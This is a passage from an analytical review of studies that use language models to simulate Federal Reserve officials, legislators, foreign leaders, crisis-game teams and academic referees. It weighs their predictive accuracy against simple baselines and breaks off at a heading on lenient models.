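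When they added political pressure to the simulation, Waller dissented in 88% of runs and Bowman still never did. The university article *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (George Washington University, 2026) presents the simulated dissent as an impressive match with reality. But Waller's dissent was close to being an assumption of the pressure scenario, which treated him as the favourite to become the next chair, lowered his preferred rate for that reason and made it easier for him to dissent in favour of a cut. Sinclair stresses in the article that the system is a simulator and not a forecaster.

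The 2026 results are even less clear. In the appendix to the July version, the text lists two doves, Neel Kashkari and Waller, as the most frequent dissenters in the baseline scenario, but the tables attribute the dissents to three hawks, Lorie Logan, Beth Hammack and Bowman. The tables appear to be left over from an earlier version of the simulation. The committee's rate is nearly the same in the text and the tables, so an accurate rate is weak evidence that the simulation has identified the right dissenters.

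In October 2026 the Fed held rates by 10 votes to 2, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*. The dissenters, Hammack and Lisa Cook, both wanted a rise of 25 basis points, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Hammack's persona had been a hawk in the April simulations, but Cook's had been a dove who worried about jobs. In a scenario with a new oil shock in the autumn, the simulated Cook joined four other doves in dissenting from a slight tightening. Her real vote shows how quickly a persona can go out of date, though it is not a fair test of the forecast, because the real economy differed from the scenario and Cook had six months to change her mind. A persona built from her speeches in October might have done better.

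Holm-Hadulla sees another problem in giving all the simulated members the same reports, so that they differ only in their personas. Real members get their information from different places, and some of what they know is private.

A proper test would count how many real dissents the simulation predicted and how many it predicted that never happened. Even Hou and colleagues' measure of individual agents' accuracy doesn't do this. Their three agents represent types of official, not named members, and it scores each agent's vote against the committee's decision, so an agent that correctly predicted a dissent would be marked wrong.

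### What happens when the President demands a cut?

Kazinnik and Sinclair also use the simulated committee to study hypothetical events. In one experiment, set at the July 2026 meeting, the President demands a rate of 2.625%, one percentage point below the existing rate. In the private version, the software moves the chair's proposal towards the demand without the other members' knowledge. Between eight and all eleven of the other members vote against the proposal, the committee falls back on the median, and the rate ends up at 3.80% instead of 3.81%.

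In the public version, everyone hears about the President's demand but receives no new economic information, and the final rate is still 9.7 basis points lower than under private pressure. That shift is small, but a committee rounding to its usual steps could hold rates where it would otherwise have raised them. When the President instead demands a rise of one percentage point, the rate goes up by 11.5 basis points. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can stop a chair who has given in to the President but cannot keep a public campaign from changing what members want.

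Nobody knows if real members would react like this. The backtest can't show this, because it only measures how closely the simulation follows ordinary decisions. Kazinnik and Sinclair compare their result to President Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns before the 1972 election, when policy did become looser. But that single episode has several possible explanations and can't confirm that officials move a tenth of the way towards whatever a President asks for.

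It is also unclear whether the shift reflects how officials behave. Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that the demand gives members a number to coordinate around. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's answers drift towards any prominent number in the prompt, whoever it comes from. Real officials may be suggestible in the same way, but they may also resist to show their independence, which would move the rate in the opposite direction. Two other wordings of the campaign had similar effects, so the result doesn't depend on a particular phrase, but both explanations are consistent with that.

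Researchers could easily add a control by attributing the same demand to someone with no power over the Fed, such as a newspaper columnist. If the simulated members shifted just as much, the experiment would have measured the model's suggestibility, not the effect of political pressure. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with other models, or look for shifts in officials' speeches after real public demands, of which there were many in 2025.

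### Personas that resemble real officials

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) tested simulations of individual members, though mostly on how they sound and where they stand relative to each other. The personas cover 17 of the 19 officials who take part in FOMC meetings, including Reserve Bank presidents without a vote that year. Each persona consists of GPT-4o mini, a short biography and a few statements retrieved from the official's public record.

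The first measure of likeness, identifiability, is how easily one can tell the personas apart. All 17 answered the same 30 questions about monetary policy, and a statistical classifier predicted which persona had written each answer. Random guessing would be right 6% of the time. The classifier was right 13% of the time when the personas had only a biography, and 48% when they had three retrieved statements. Jeffrey Schmid of Kansas City had the most recognisable persona, at 93%, even though it had the fewest statements to draw on. The persona of Jerome Powell, the chair throughout the period tested, was among the least recognisable, probably because a chair speaks for the consensus.

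However, a persona that is easy to identify can still be wrong. This measure compares the personas only with each other, not with the real officials, so a simulated Schmid with distinctive but invented opinions would score just as well.

The other measure, detectability, does compare the personas with the real officials. Helm and Dassori gave each persona the first half of statements it had not seen and had it complete them. A second classifier then tried to separate the real endings from the generated ones. The score is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. The personas scored 0.23, which means the classifier was right about 62% of the time. Two samples of the same official's real statements scored 0.15, so the personas came quite close to the best possible result.

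The score depends heavily on how much of the statement the persona sees. When Helm and Dassori revealed only a quarter of it, the score rose to 0.53, or about 77% correct. GPT-4o mini produced the "real" statements by condensing passages from officials' speeches and transcripts into single sentences, and it also wrote the personas' endings. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the same model having written both.

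Some simulations can be checked only for their likeness to the person. UVA Darden's *What would Greenspan or Volcker say today* (2026) describes FOMC Oracle, a tool that models how Fed chairs going back to Burns might answer today's policy questions. Burns died in 1987, so his predicted answer to a question about 2026 can never be compared with a real one.

Helm and Dassori could at least compare their personas with the officials' reputations. They placed each persona's answers on a scale between sample hawkish and dovish statements, then compared the resulting order of officials with one based on news coverage. The rank correlation was 0.63, which on their measure means the two orders agreed on about four out of five pairs of officials. The personas therefore reflected the officials' general leanings, but the simulation added nothing here, because averaging everything an official had said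 also gave 0.63.

To forecast decisions, they began each question with the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates. They then averaged the personas' positions on the scale and used the average to predict a rise, a hold or a cut at each of the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always predict a hold | 47% |
| Same economic data, no personas | 50% |
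| Ask each persona how it would vote | 53% |
| Average position of all personas | 69% |
| Position of the chair's persona alone | 69% |
| Repeat the last decision | 78% |

The personas' average position predicted decisions much better than a statistical model that used the same economic data, so their answers contained useful information. It also predicted the direction of rates over the following year fairly well. But it did worse than assuming the Fed would repeat its last decision, and it missed all six cuts. It was right at two of the seven meetings where the Fed switched between raising, holding and cutting, all of which that assumption gets wrong. On the meetings after GPT-4o mini's training data ended, in late 2023, it did no better than always predicting a hold.

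The retrieved statements could also contain information that only became available later. The Fed publishes its full meeting transcripts after five years, so Helm and Dassori didn't let the personas retrieve a transcript until its release date. Accuracy rose from 69% to 75% when they made transcripts available from the date of the meeting, because the personas could then use what officials had said in private.

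The table also shows that the chair's persona alone did exactly as well as all 17 personas together. The differences between members that Helm and Dassori tried to capture had almost no effect on predicting the decision, at least under Powell.

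## Legislators and foreign leaders

Simulations of legislators have published scores but simulations of foreign leaders so far do not, because legislators leave researchers much more material for testing. A member of parliament may cast hundreds of recorded votes a year, while the Federal Reserve's voters make eight scheduled decisions. The member's party has often explained its position in a debate before the vote. A president decides whether to start a war or accept a ceasefire a few times in a career, and the reasons and the rejected options often stay secret.

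### Playing 710 members of the European Parliament

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 47 of the parliament's most important votes of 2024, in which 710 members voted or abstained 27,770 times in total. Llama 3.1 70B performed best. According to its developer, its training data end before the first of these votes.

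One type of persona listed the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of national parties with similar politics). The other was a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. The list worked slightly better with the larger models.

The researchers also told the model what each proposal was about, using the speeches in which each group's representative explains the group's position before the vote. The official documents were too long for the model, and press releases mostly described the benefits. The researchers shuffled the speeches and removed the names of politicians, parties and groups, so that the text didn't identify who had made each argument. The model then wrote out its reasoning and chose a vote.

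The simulation had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, while always predicting "for" scored 0.666. For each kind of vote, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of real votes of that kind that it predicted correctly. Weighted F1 averages these scores, giving more weight to common kinds of vote. This differs from the percentage of correct predictions. About 77% of the real votes were "for", so always predicting "for" would be right about 77% of the time, despite scoring 0.666.

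| Group | Simulation | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 0.711 | 0.521 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.867 | 0.768 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| European People's Party (EPP, centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID, far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 |
| Members without a group | 0.596 | 0.413 |

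The high scores for the Socialists and Renew are weak evidence of predictive skill, because these groups supported nearly everything and the simulation did barely better than assuming they would. It added most for the far right, where its score was lowest.

### How far would the party line get?

A forecaster can use the party line only if she knows it before the vote. Kreutner and colleagues tested a simple way to guess it. They classified the speech by a group's own representative as supportive or not and predicted that the whole group would vote accordingly. This method scored 0.762 with BERT, a much older and smaller language model that they had fine-tuned on earlier speeches, and 0.755 with Llama. The simulation did a little better, even though it wasn't told which speech came from which group. But for the EPP, the BERT method scored 0.823 and the simulation 0.804.

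Someone who knew how each group was going to vote would do much better. In a larger collection of European Parliament votes, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, found that members agreed with their group 95% of the time on average. Their test set leaves out abstentions and contains equal numbers of votes for and against, which makes it harder than ordinary voting:

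| Basis of the prediction | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o with the topic and the member's gender | 50.4% |
| How the member's group usually voted in the past | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o with the topic and the member's own speech | 84.2% |
| How the member's group voted on this proposal | 88.3% |

GPT-4o did well only when it could read what the member had said about the proposal in the debate. This is closer to reading comprehension than to forecasting, and the model still made mistakes. When one member said that of course the Commission never makes mistakes, the model missed the sarcasm and predicted a vote in favour. It also mistook harsh criticism of how a policy had worked for opposition, even when the speaker ended by supporting the proposal. Colleagues' votes predicted a member's vote slightly better than the member's own speech did.

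Neither study reports how many defections the models predicted correctly. The simulated members studied by Kreutner and colleagues disagreed with others in their group almost as much as real members do. But as with the simulated Fed's dissents, this doesn't show that the models correctly predicted which members would disagree. The researchers say the models struggled to predict when centrist politicians would break with their group.

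The personas may not contain enough information to predict defections. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a persona consisting of only a name scored 0.681. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. National parties sometimes break with their European group, so knowing a member's party should help predict some defections, but it can't help predict which members will break with their own national party.

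The models also predicted abstentions poorly. Abstentions made up about 6% of votes, but Llama almost never predicted them. Qwen2.5 72B predicted more, but only about one in eight of its predicted abstentions was real, and it found fewer than one in ten of the real ones. Abstaining is often a tactical choice for legislators whose national party and European group disagree, and the prompt contained nothing about such conflicts.

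The model correctly predicted a group's majority position 86% of the time. Its errors included predicting that the EPP would support new rules on driving licences and stricter emission limits for heavy vehicles, both of which the group opposed. Kreutner and colleagues saw some wrong predictions come with plausible arguments that used real details of a politician's life to defend a position she had not taken.

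All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models from late 2026 would probably misread fewer speeches. They would still need evidence of a member's disagreements with her party to predict her defections.

### When the speeches argued the opposite

About two thirds of the speeches in the prompts supported the proposals, which might have pushed the model towards voting "for". To test this, Kreutner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write a speech taking the opposite side from each original, using only the information in the original. Three people checked one of these speeches per proposal, and by majority judgement 43 of the 47 took the opposite side.

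Without a persona, the model supported 43 of the 47 proposals after the real speeches and 32 after the invented ones. With personas, the score for predicting the real votes fell only from 0.772 with the real speeches to 0.753 with the invented ones. (Both scores come from a version without written reasoning, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.793.) This suggests that most of the simulation's accuracy came from the personas and the subject of the proposal, not from which side the speeches took.

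Simulated Socialists, Greens and liberals voted much as before, but simulated members of The Left, the ECR and the far right switched to "against" much more often. The researchers conclude that models have trouble keeping to views that differ from their own centre-left leaning. Another possible explanation is that these members were already closer to opposing many proposals, so a few hostile speeches were enough to change their votes.

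The results from the smaller Llama model favour the researchers' view. Its simulated far-right members switched in both directions. On a typical proposal, about 14% of the group's simulated votes changed from "against" to "for", even though most debates had become more hostile. No simulated Socialists switched in either direction on a typical proposal. The invented speeches may also have differed from the real ones in length and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments. The results are still a good reason to test a simulated opponent with arguments that the real one has already heard and rejected.

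### Predicting Congress from tweets

American legislators publish a great deal of text, which gives a simulation more information than a list of attributes would. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used a database of more than 3 million tweets by members of Congress. Each simulation consisted of Llama 3 8B, an instruction naming the member, and an earlier tweet by that member on a related subject.

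A test similar to the one for simulated Fed officials measured how closely the model's text resembled real text. The model completed tweets from their first 20 characters. For 16 of 100 members, a classifier was no better at telling the generated tweets from real ones than at telling two sets of real tweets apart.

The vote test was more indirect, because the researchers never asked the simulated members how they would vote. For each of 13 bills, they had ChatGPT write 20 questions, such as whether the member supported the bill's COVID-19 relief measures. Each simulated member answered every question 20 times, each time as a tweet. Software converted the answers to numbers and placed members who gave similar answers near each other on a map. It then predicted each member's vote on a bill from the votes that the members closest to them on the map cast on that bill.

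The median accuracy across the 13 bills was 87%, compared with 62% for a map based on the retrieved tweets alone. Helm and colleagues conclude that the model used tweets with little information about the vote to produce text with much more. They may be right, but the model also received each member's name and may have drawn on training data about the member's party. Running the model with the names but no tweets would show how much the tweets contributed.

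The method also used nine tenths of the votes on a bill to predict the remaining tenth, information that isn't available before a vote. The party-line baseline had the same advantage. It beat the simulation on some bills, but the researchers report that the simulation did better where many members broke with their party.

They therefore also proposed a "flip score" to predict defections in the Senate after the House has voted. A senator's score depends on the distance on the map to the nearest House member of the same party who voted against that party. The shorter the distance, the higher the score. If nobody from the party defected in the House, all of its senators get zero. On the four bills that reached a recorded vote in both chambers, senators with higher scores defected more often.

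This is one of the few attempts to predict individual defections, and it could help a lobbyist decide whom to call. But it covers only four bills, and for two of them the House and Senate votes were only one day and five days apart. The researchers also don't compare the score with a senator's past record of voting against the party, which would show whether the simulated tweets add anything to what a lobbyist already knows.

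A Swiss project separates its source material from its test more clearly in time. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes simulated lawmakers built from parliamentary records of 2003 to 2023 and tested on twelve legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Simulated lawmakers from the same party deliberate and write a joint statement meant to represent the range of opinion within the party better than its official communications do. This is a different task from predicting which lawmakers will break with their party.

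### Scoring a speech without the speaker

Votes are easy to score because there are only a few possible answers. For a study of speeches, *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) fine-tuned five small open models on British parliamentary speeches and scored about 28,000 speeches that the models generated. The prompts specified a party, its political orientation, a topic, the type of debate and the chamber, but not a particular member.

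Some of the scores measure how natural or varied the language is. Others come from a language model that rates each speech from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, relevance and authenticity. Two more compare the generated speech with five human speeches from the same kind of context.

The researchers' own two measures concern politics. Party Alignment is the similarity between a speech and the party's average speech. Political Spectrum Alignment takes the speech's similarity to the average speech of the closest political orientation, then lowers that score according to how far that orientation is from the expected one on a scale from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). For example, if the similarity is 0.9 and the closest orientation is 4 points from the expected one, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.6.

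None of these measures compares the generated speech with what a particular member said. An exact reproduction of a rebel's speech might even score lower on Party Alignment than a standard speech for her party. The measures are reasonable for a benchmark of parliamentary style, but a high score doesn't show that a model can predict what an individual member would say. The same dataset includes the speakers' names and the questions that some of them were answering, so researchers could test this better by giving a model the member's name and the question, then checking whether its answer makes the same points as the real one.

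### The CIA's virtual presidents

CIA analysts have long used secret intelligence and public information to profile foreign leaders and predict their behaviour. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The New York Times, January 2025) reported that the agency had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, called it "a fantastic example" of an app that the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply.

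He praised the project's speed and cost, not its accuracy. Nover notes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency gave no details of the technology, any contractors involved or how it keeps the conversations secure. No accuracy figure or list of the leaders appears to be public.

In more recent news about the CIA's use of AI in general, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) also reports that he expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis said they will help with basic tasks but will not "do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

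The CIA may well have tested the chatbot privately. It could compare dated forecasts with what leaders later did, and it has information that no outside researcher has. Outsiders can't tell whether it has done so, and the closest public evidence comes from crisis games.

### Experts playing officials

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts playing a crisis game in 48 teams. The experts acted as officials advising the US President during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan their next steps. Across both moves, they could choose from 21 actions.

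The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate the discussions and decisions of similar teams. They found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. A model could match the experts' frequency for an action and still choose it in the wrong games.

The simulated discussions were also unrealistic. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when prompted to debate, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". The descriptions of the players made no detectable difference, which is a more serious problem for simulating a particular leader. Teams of "strict pacifists" chose much the same actions as teams of "aggressive sociopaths". If such extreme descriptions don't change a model's output, the difference between two cautious prime ministers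 probably won't either. These models are old, though, and each one wrote the whole team's conversation, so a newer model playing a single person might do much better.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) describes four crisis simulations in which six newer models took part, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The human players were groups of MBA students, not experts. They played countries or organisations in crises over the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

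In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The best first-round results are clearly better than guessing, but the second-round results are not.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people revise their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated. The prompt may explain the difference more simply. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt has the model choose for both rounds at once. The models therefore seem to have made their second-round choices without the first-round results.

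In their explanations, the models mostly emphasized stability and cooperation and seldom reasoned in openly adversarial terms. This would be a problem when simulating a leader who wants a confrontation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found a related bias in earlier models, which often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If that bias carries over from recommending policy to playing a leader, a simulated Chinese or Russian president will seem too restrained.

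### Why matching the experts is not enough

A model could agree perfectly with the experts and still fail to predict the official, because an expert playing a president is also guessing. She doesn't have his intelligence briefings or private promises to allies, and she won't lose office or start a war if she is wrong. The game also compares averages across many teams, but a real crisis has one president, who may be unusual.

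Errors can also add up. Suppose a model agrees with the experts on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and the experts agree with the real official on 80%. The model could agree with the official on anywhere from 60% of decisions, if the two sets of disagreements never fall on the same decisions, to 100%, if they always do. Nobody has measured how often the experts in the crisis games agree with real officials. The experts also played American officials, so the results are even weaker evidence about simulated foreign leaders.

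### Questions for an analyst to check

Still, a virtual president can be useful without being accurate. An analyst who asks one about new sanctions might get an answer about a rival in the president's party whom she had not considered. She can then look for evidence that the rival matters, and if she finds none, she has lost only an hour. She can also quickly test many versions of a diplomatic message for ways the leader might misread it. These uses fit Ellis's statement that AI won't do the analysts' thinking for them.

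Treating the answer as a forecast is much riskier. If the persona comes from the agency's own profile of the leader, the chatbot will tend to repeat the profile's assumptions in the leader's voice, and an analyst might mistake this for independent confirmation. A leader's speeches are a poor guide to his intentions when he gives them to deceive foreign governments. When several analysts use the same chatbot, they may all overlook the same possibility.

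The agency's own standards for evidence are another reason for caution. Fortune (2024) quoted Mulchandani as saying that analysts must be able to show "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". An analyst can show this for an intercepted call or a speech that the chatbot retrieves, but not for a sentence that the chatbot composes.

The CIA could test whether the chatbot also helps predict what leaders will do. Before a summit or a deadline, one group of analysts could record their predictions after using the chatbot, and another group could record theirs without using it. The agency could then compare both sets of predictions with the leader's decision, and with the simple prediction that he will continue his current policy.

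## Journal and conference referees

Academic referees have to write down their reasons, whereas foreign leaders often keep theirs secret. In peer review, a journal's editors or a conference's organisers send a submitted paper to a few other experts, usually anonymous, who list its strengths and weaknesses and advise whether to publish it. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also asks referees for a score and publishes their reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. *Nature Communications* publishes referees' reports on papers it accepts. Researchers can therefore compare a model's review of a paper with several real ones.

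Authors ask models to play the referee mainly because real reviews are slow. Jiang and Ng write in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* that they built Stanford's Agentic Reviewer after talking to a student who had received six rejections in three years and waited about six months for each round of feedback. The ICML conference offered authors AI feedback before its January 2026 deadline. The feedback covered about 4,500 papers and took about half an hour for each.

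An author might want a simulated referee to find real flaws, forecast the score or decision, or predict a particular referee's objections. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others, partly because every referee may miss a real flaw, or one may get a paper rejected with a mistaken objection.

### Do models and referees raise the same points?

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early large comparison of GPT-4's reviews with those of human referees. It covered 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. The researchers chose recent papers to avoid ones in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 split every review, human or generated, into separate criticisms and matched those that made the same point. The overlap is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that also appear in another's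 review. If a referee makes three of GPT-4's ten criticisms, the overlap is 30%.

| Reviews compared | Nature-family journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one referee | 30.9% | 39.2% |
| Two referees | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4's review of a different paper and one referee | 0.4% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 therefore agreed with a referee about as often as a second referee did. The last row shows that this agreement didn't come from generic complaints that fit any paper.

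However, the table gives the share of GPT-4's criticisms that a referee also made. An author preparing for a referee needs the share of the referee's criticisms that GPT-4 anticipated, and those figures were lower. In the journals, GPT-4 was worst at anticipating criticisms that only one referee made. It raised 11% of these, compared with 21% of those that two referees made and 32% of those that three or more made.

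Newer models can also read a paper's code and supplementary files. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 82 Nature-family papers. A single model raised about 27% of a referee's criticisms, and a second referee raised about 26%. The models did this with about four criticisms per review, while the referees averaged nine.

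The models were better at predicting which part of a paper a referee would criticise than what the criticism would be. One model criticised the same part of the paper for 64% of a referee's points, compared with 44% for a second referee. Three models together reached 83%, but they made the same criticism only 46% of the time. An author might correctly expect criticism of a figure and prepare to defend its error bars, but the referee might object to something else about it.

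Consulting three models is also less like consulting three referees than it sounds. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one model with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point. For two referees the figure was about 3%. (Part of the gap comes from the referees' longer reviews, which produce more pairs that cannot match.)

A model can also look better than it is by writing more, just as a simulated justice can cover more legal issues by asking more questions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with referees on 50 ICLR papers and 31 from *Nature Communications*, using the versions the referees had seen. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses the referees had together found, while a human referee raised 27% of those found by the others. But GPT-5's reviews averaged about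 3,400 words, while the referees' averaged 454. GPT-5's advantage largely disappeared when the researchers counted only as many of its criticisms as a typical referee makes.

GPT-5 did better on the most important concerns, raising 46% of those classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones.

### Predicting scores and decisions

Jiang and Ng adapted their tool to predict ICLR scores. It rates a paper on seven qualities, such as originality and clarity, and a formula fitted to 150 papers combines the ratings into one score. On 147 other papers, the rank correlation between the tool's score and one referee's score was 0.42. The correlation between two referees' scores was 0.41, so Jiang and Ng suggest the tool is approaching human-level performance.

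The tool predicts a referee's score about as well as another referee's score would, but a better forecast is possible. Like a survey answer, a score can be divided into a judgement that referees share and the individual's own deviation from it. If two referees' scores have a correlation of 0.41, a perfect forecast of the shared judgement would have a correlation of about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with either score, well above the tool's. Even that forecast would explain only 41% of the variation in one referee's scores, because the rest depends on who the referee is.

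Models can partly predict referees' ratings from a small part of the paper. In *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), five models read only abstracts and introductions, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.35 with the real ones. Fichtl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between GPT-5's scores and the referees' average. An average is easier to predict than a single score because individual deviations partly cancel out. The two open models in that study, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, showed no significant correlation.

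Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three newer models on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third were rejected papers, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were among the few chosen for a talk. These are the median scores out of 10:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referees (average per paper) | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
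| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. The referees did distinguish them, but they had an advantage because the conference used their scores to make the decisions. The models may have had an advantage too. The researchers had to remove the decisions from the PDFs, which suggests that the models read versions the authors had already improved in response to the referees.

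*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counted the comments each system made on a paper instead of asking for scores. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, made more comments on the weaker of two papers 83% of the time. The test was fairly easy because it compared highly cited, prize-winning or top-scoring papers with rejected or low-scoring ones. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so GPT-5.5's training data may have shown which ones became famous.

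### How much do referees disagree?

In 2021 another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees, without telling either about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The committees made different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment in 2014 had similar results.

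The committees therefore agreed on 77% of the papers. But each accepted only about 23%, so predicting that a committee would reject every paper would also have been right about 77% of the time. Like predicting that legislators will vote with their party, this rule scores well overall but misses the cases that matter, which here are the accepted papers. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted.

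The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, but only three were on both lists. The models' failure to distinguish talks from posters at ICLR may therefore be due more to how inconsistently conferences choose talks than to the models.

Some of this disagreement concerned papers that could have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted certain borderline decisions as agreement, the rate of disagreement fell to 16%. Researchers with borderline papers probably want a forecast the most.

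A model can predict the average score perfectly and still miss the objection that decides a paper's fate. Suppose three referees and a model review an invented paper about diagnosing a disease from scans:

| Reviewer | Score | Criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Referee A | 8 | Too few comparisons with other methods; unclear figure |
| Referee B | 8 | Too few comparisons with other methods; small dataset |
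| Referee C | 2 | Some patients appear in both the training data and the test data |
| Model | 6 | Too few comparisons with other methods; small dataset; unclear figure |

The referees' average score is 6, as the model predicted, and each of the model's criticisms appears in at least one review. The model looks excellent on both measures, but referee C also notices that the diagnostic program had already seen some of the patients it was tested on, so its reported accuracy may be meaningless. A and B read C's review and lower their scores, and the conference rejects the paper. The author has spent a month adding comparisons with other methods.

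A conference that rejected a paper might have accepted it with a different third referee, so no simulation can predict the decision from the paper alone.

### Has anyone simulated a particular referee?

Most of these studies ask a model to play a generic referee. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, for example, told the models to take the role of "a reviewer for ICLR 2026". *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) uses six invented personas, including a "bluffer" who reads only part of the paper and a "skimmer" who makes little effort. *Generative Adversarial Reviews* (2024) comes closer to simulating individuals. It describes profiles of traits, such as strictness and favourite topics, that the system infers from past reviews.

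No published study appears to have simulated a named or individually profiled referee and compared the predicted objections with what that person wrote about a new paper. There is therefore no evidence that a model can predict a particular referee's objections, and the results for generic referees can't provide it.

Anonymity is probably the main obstacle, since outsiders usually can't tell which reviews the same person wrote. Conference organisers can, and they could run the test with the referees' consent. They would give a model a referee's earlier reviews, record its forecast before that person reviewed a new paper, and compare the forecast with the actual review. The forecast should be more accurate than one made without any earlier reviews and one made from another referee's reviews. *CoBG* (2026) describes similar simulations of 150 real board game reviewers, using profiles that GPT-5.4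 wrote from 20 to 30 of each person's reviews.

Even a successful simulation would be of limited use to most authors, because they don't know who their referees will be.

### Useful without predicting anyone

A simulated review can still be useful if it doesn't predict what any real referee would say. If it shows that two equations contradict each other, the author should fix them whether or not a referee would have noticed.

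Nguyen and colleagues tested this by inserting errors, from altered formulas to faulty reasoning, into papers from eight fields. The best system found 71.6% of them, and six models together found 83.3%. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than an author's own, but they are known to be errors.

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms written by referees and models. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best referee. The models also checked things that referees rarely have time for, such as whether the code matched the description in the paper. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear more often than the best referees' were. The scientists rated 86% of its criticisms correct, compared with 92% of theirs.

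The scientists' most common complaint was that the models' criticisms didn't reflect what was normal in a field. One of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a particle physics paper was that it didn't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The scientist who assessed this criticism said that CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps such material internal and that nobody expects authors to release it. A referee from that field would be unlikely to raise the objection, so an author who trusted the simulation would waste time preparing for it.

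The largest trial in actual use was at the AAAI-26 conference, which gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors and committee members. Of those who assessed the AI reviews, 54% found them useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Nearly half of the committee members who answered said the AI review missed points that a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

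### Lenient models and flattering prompts

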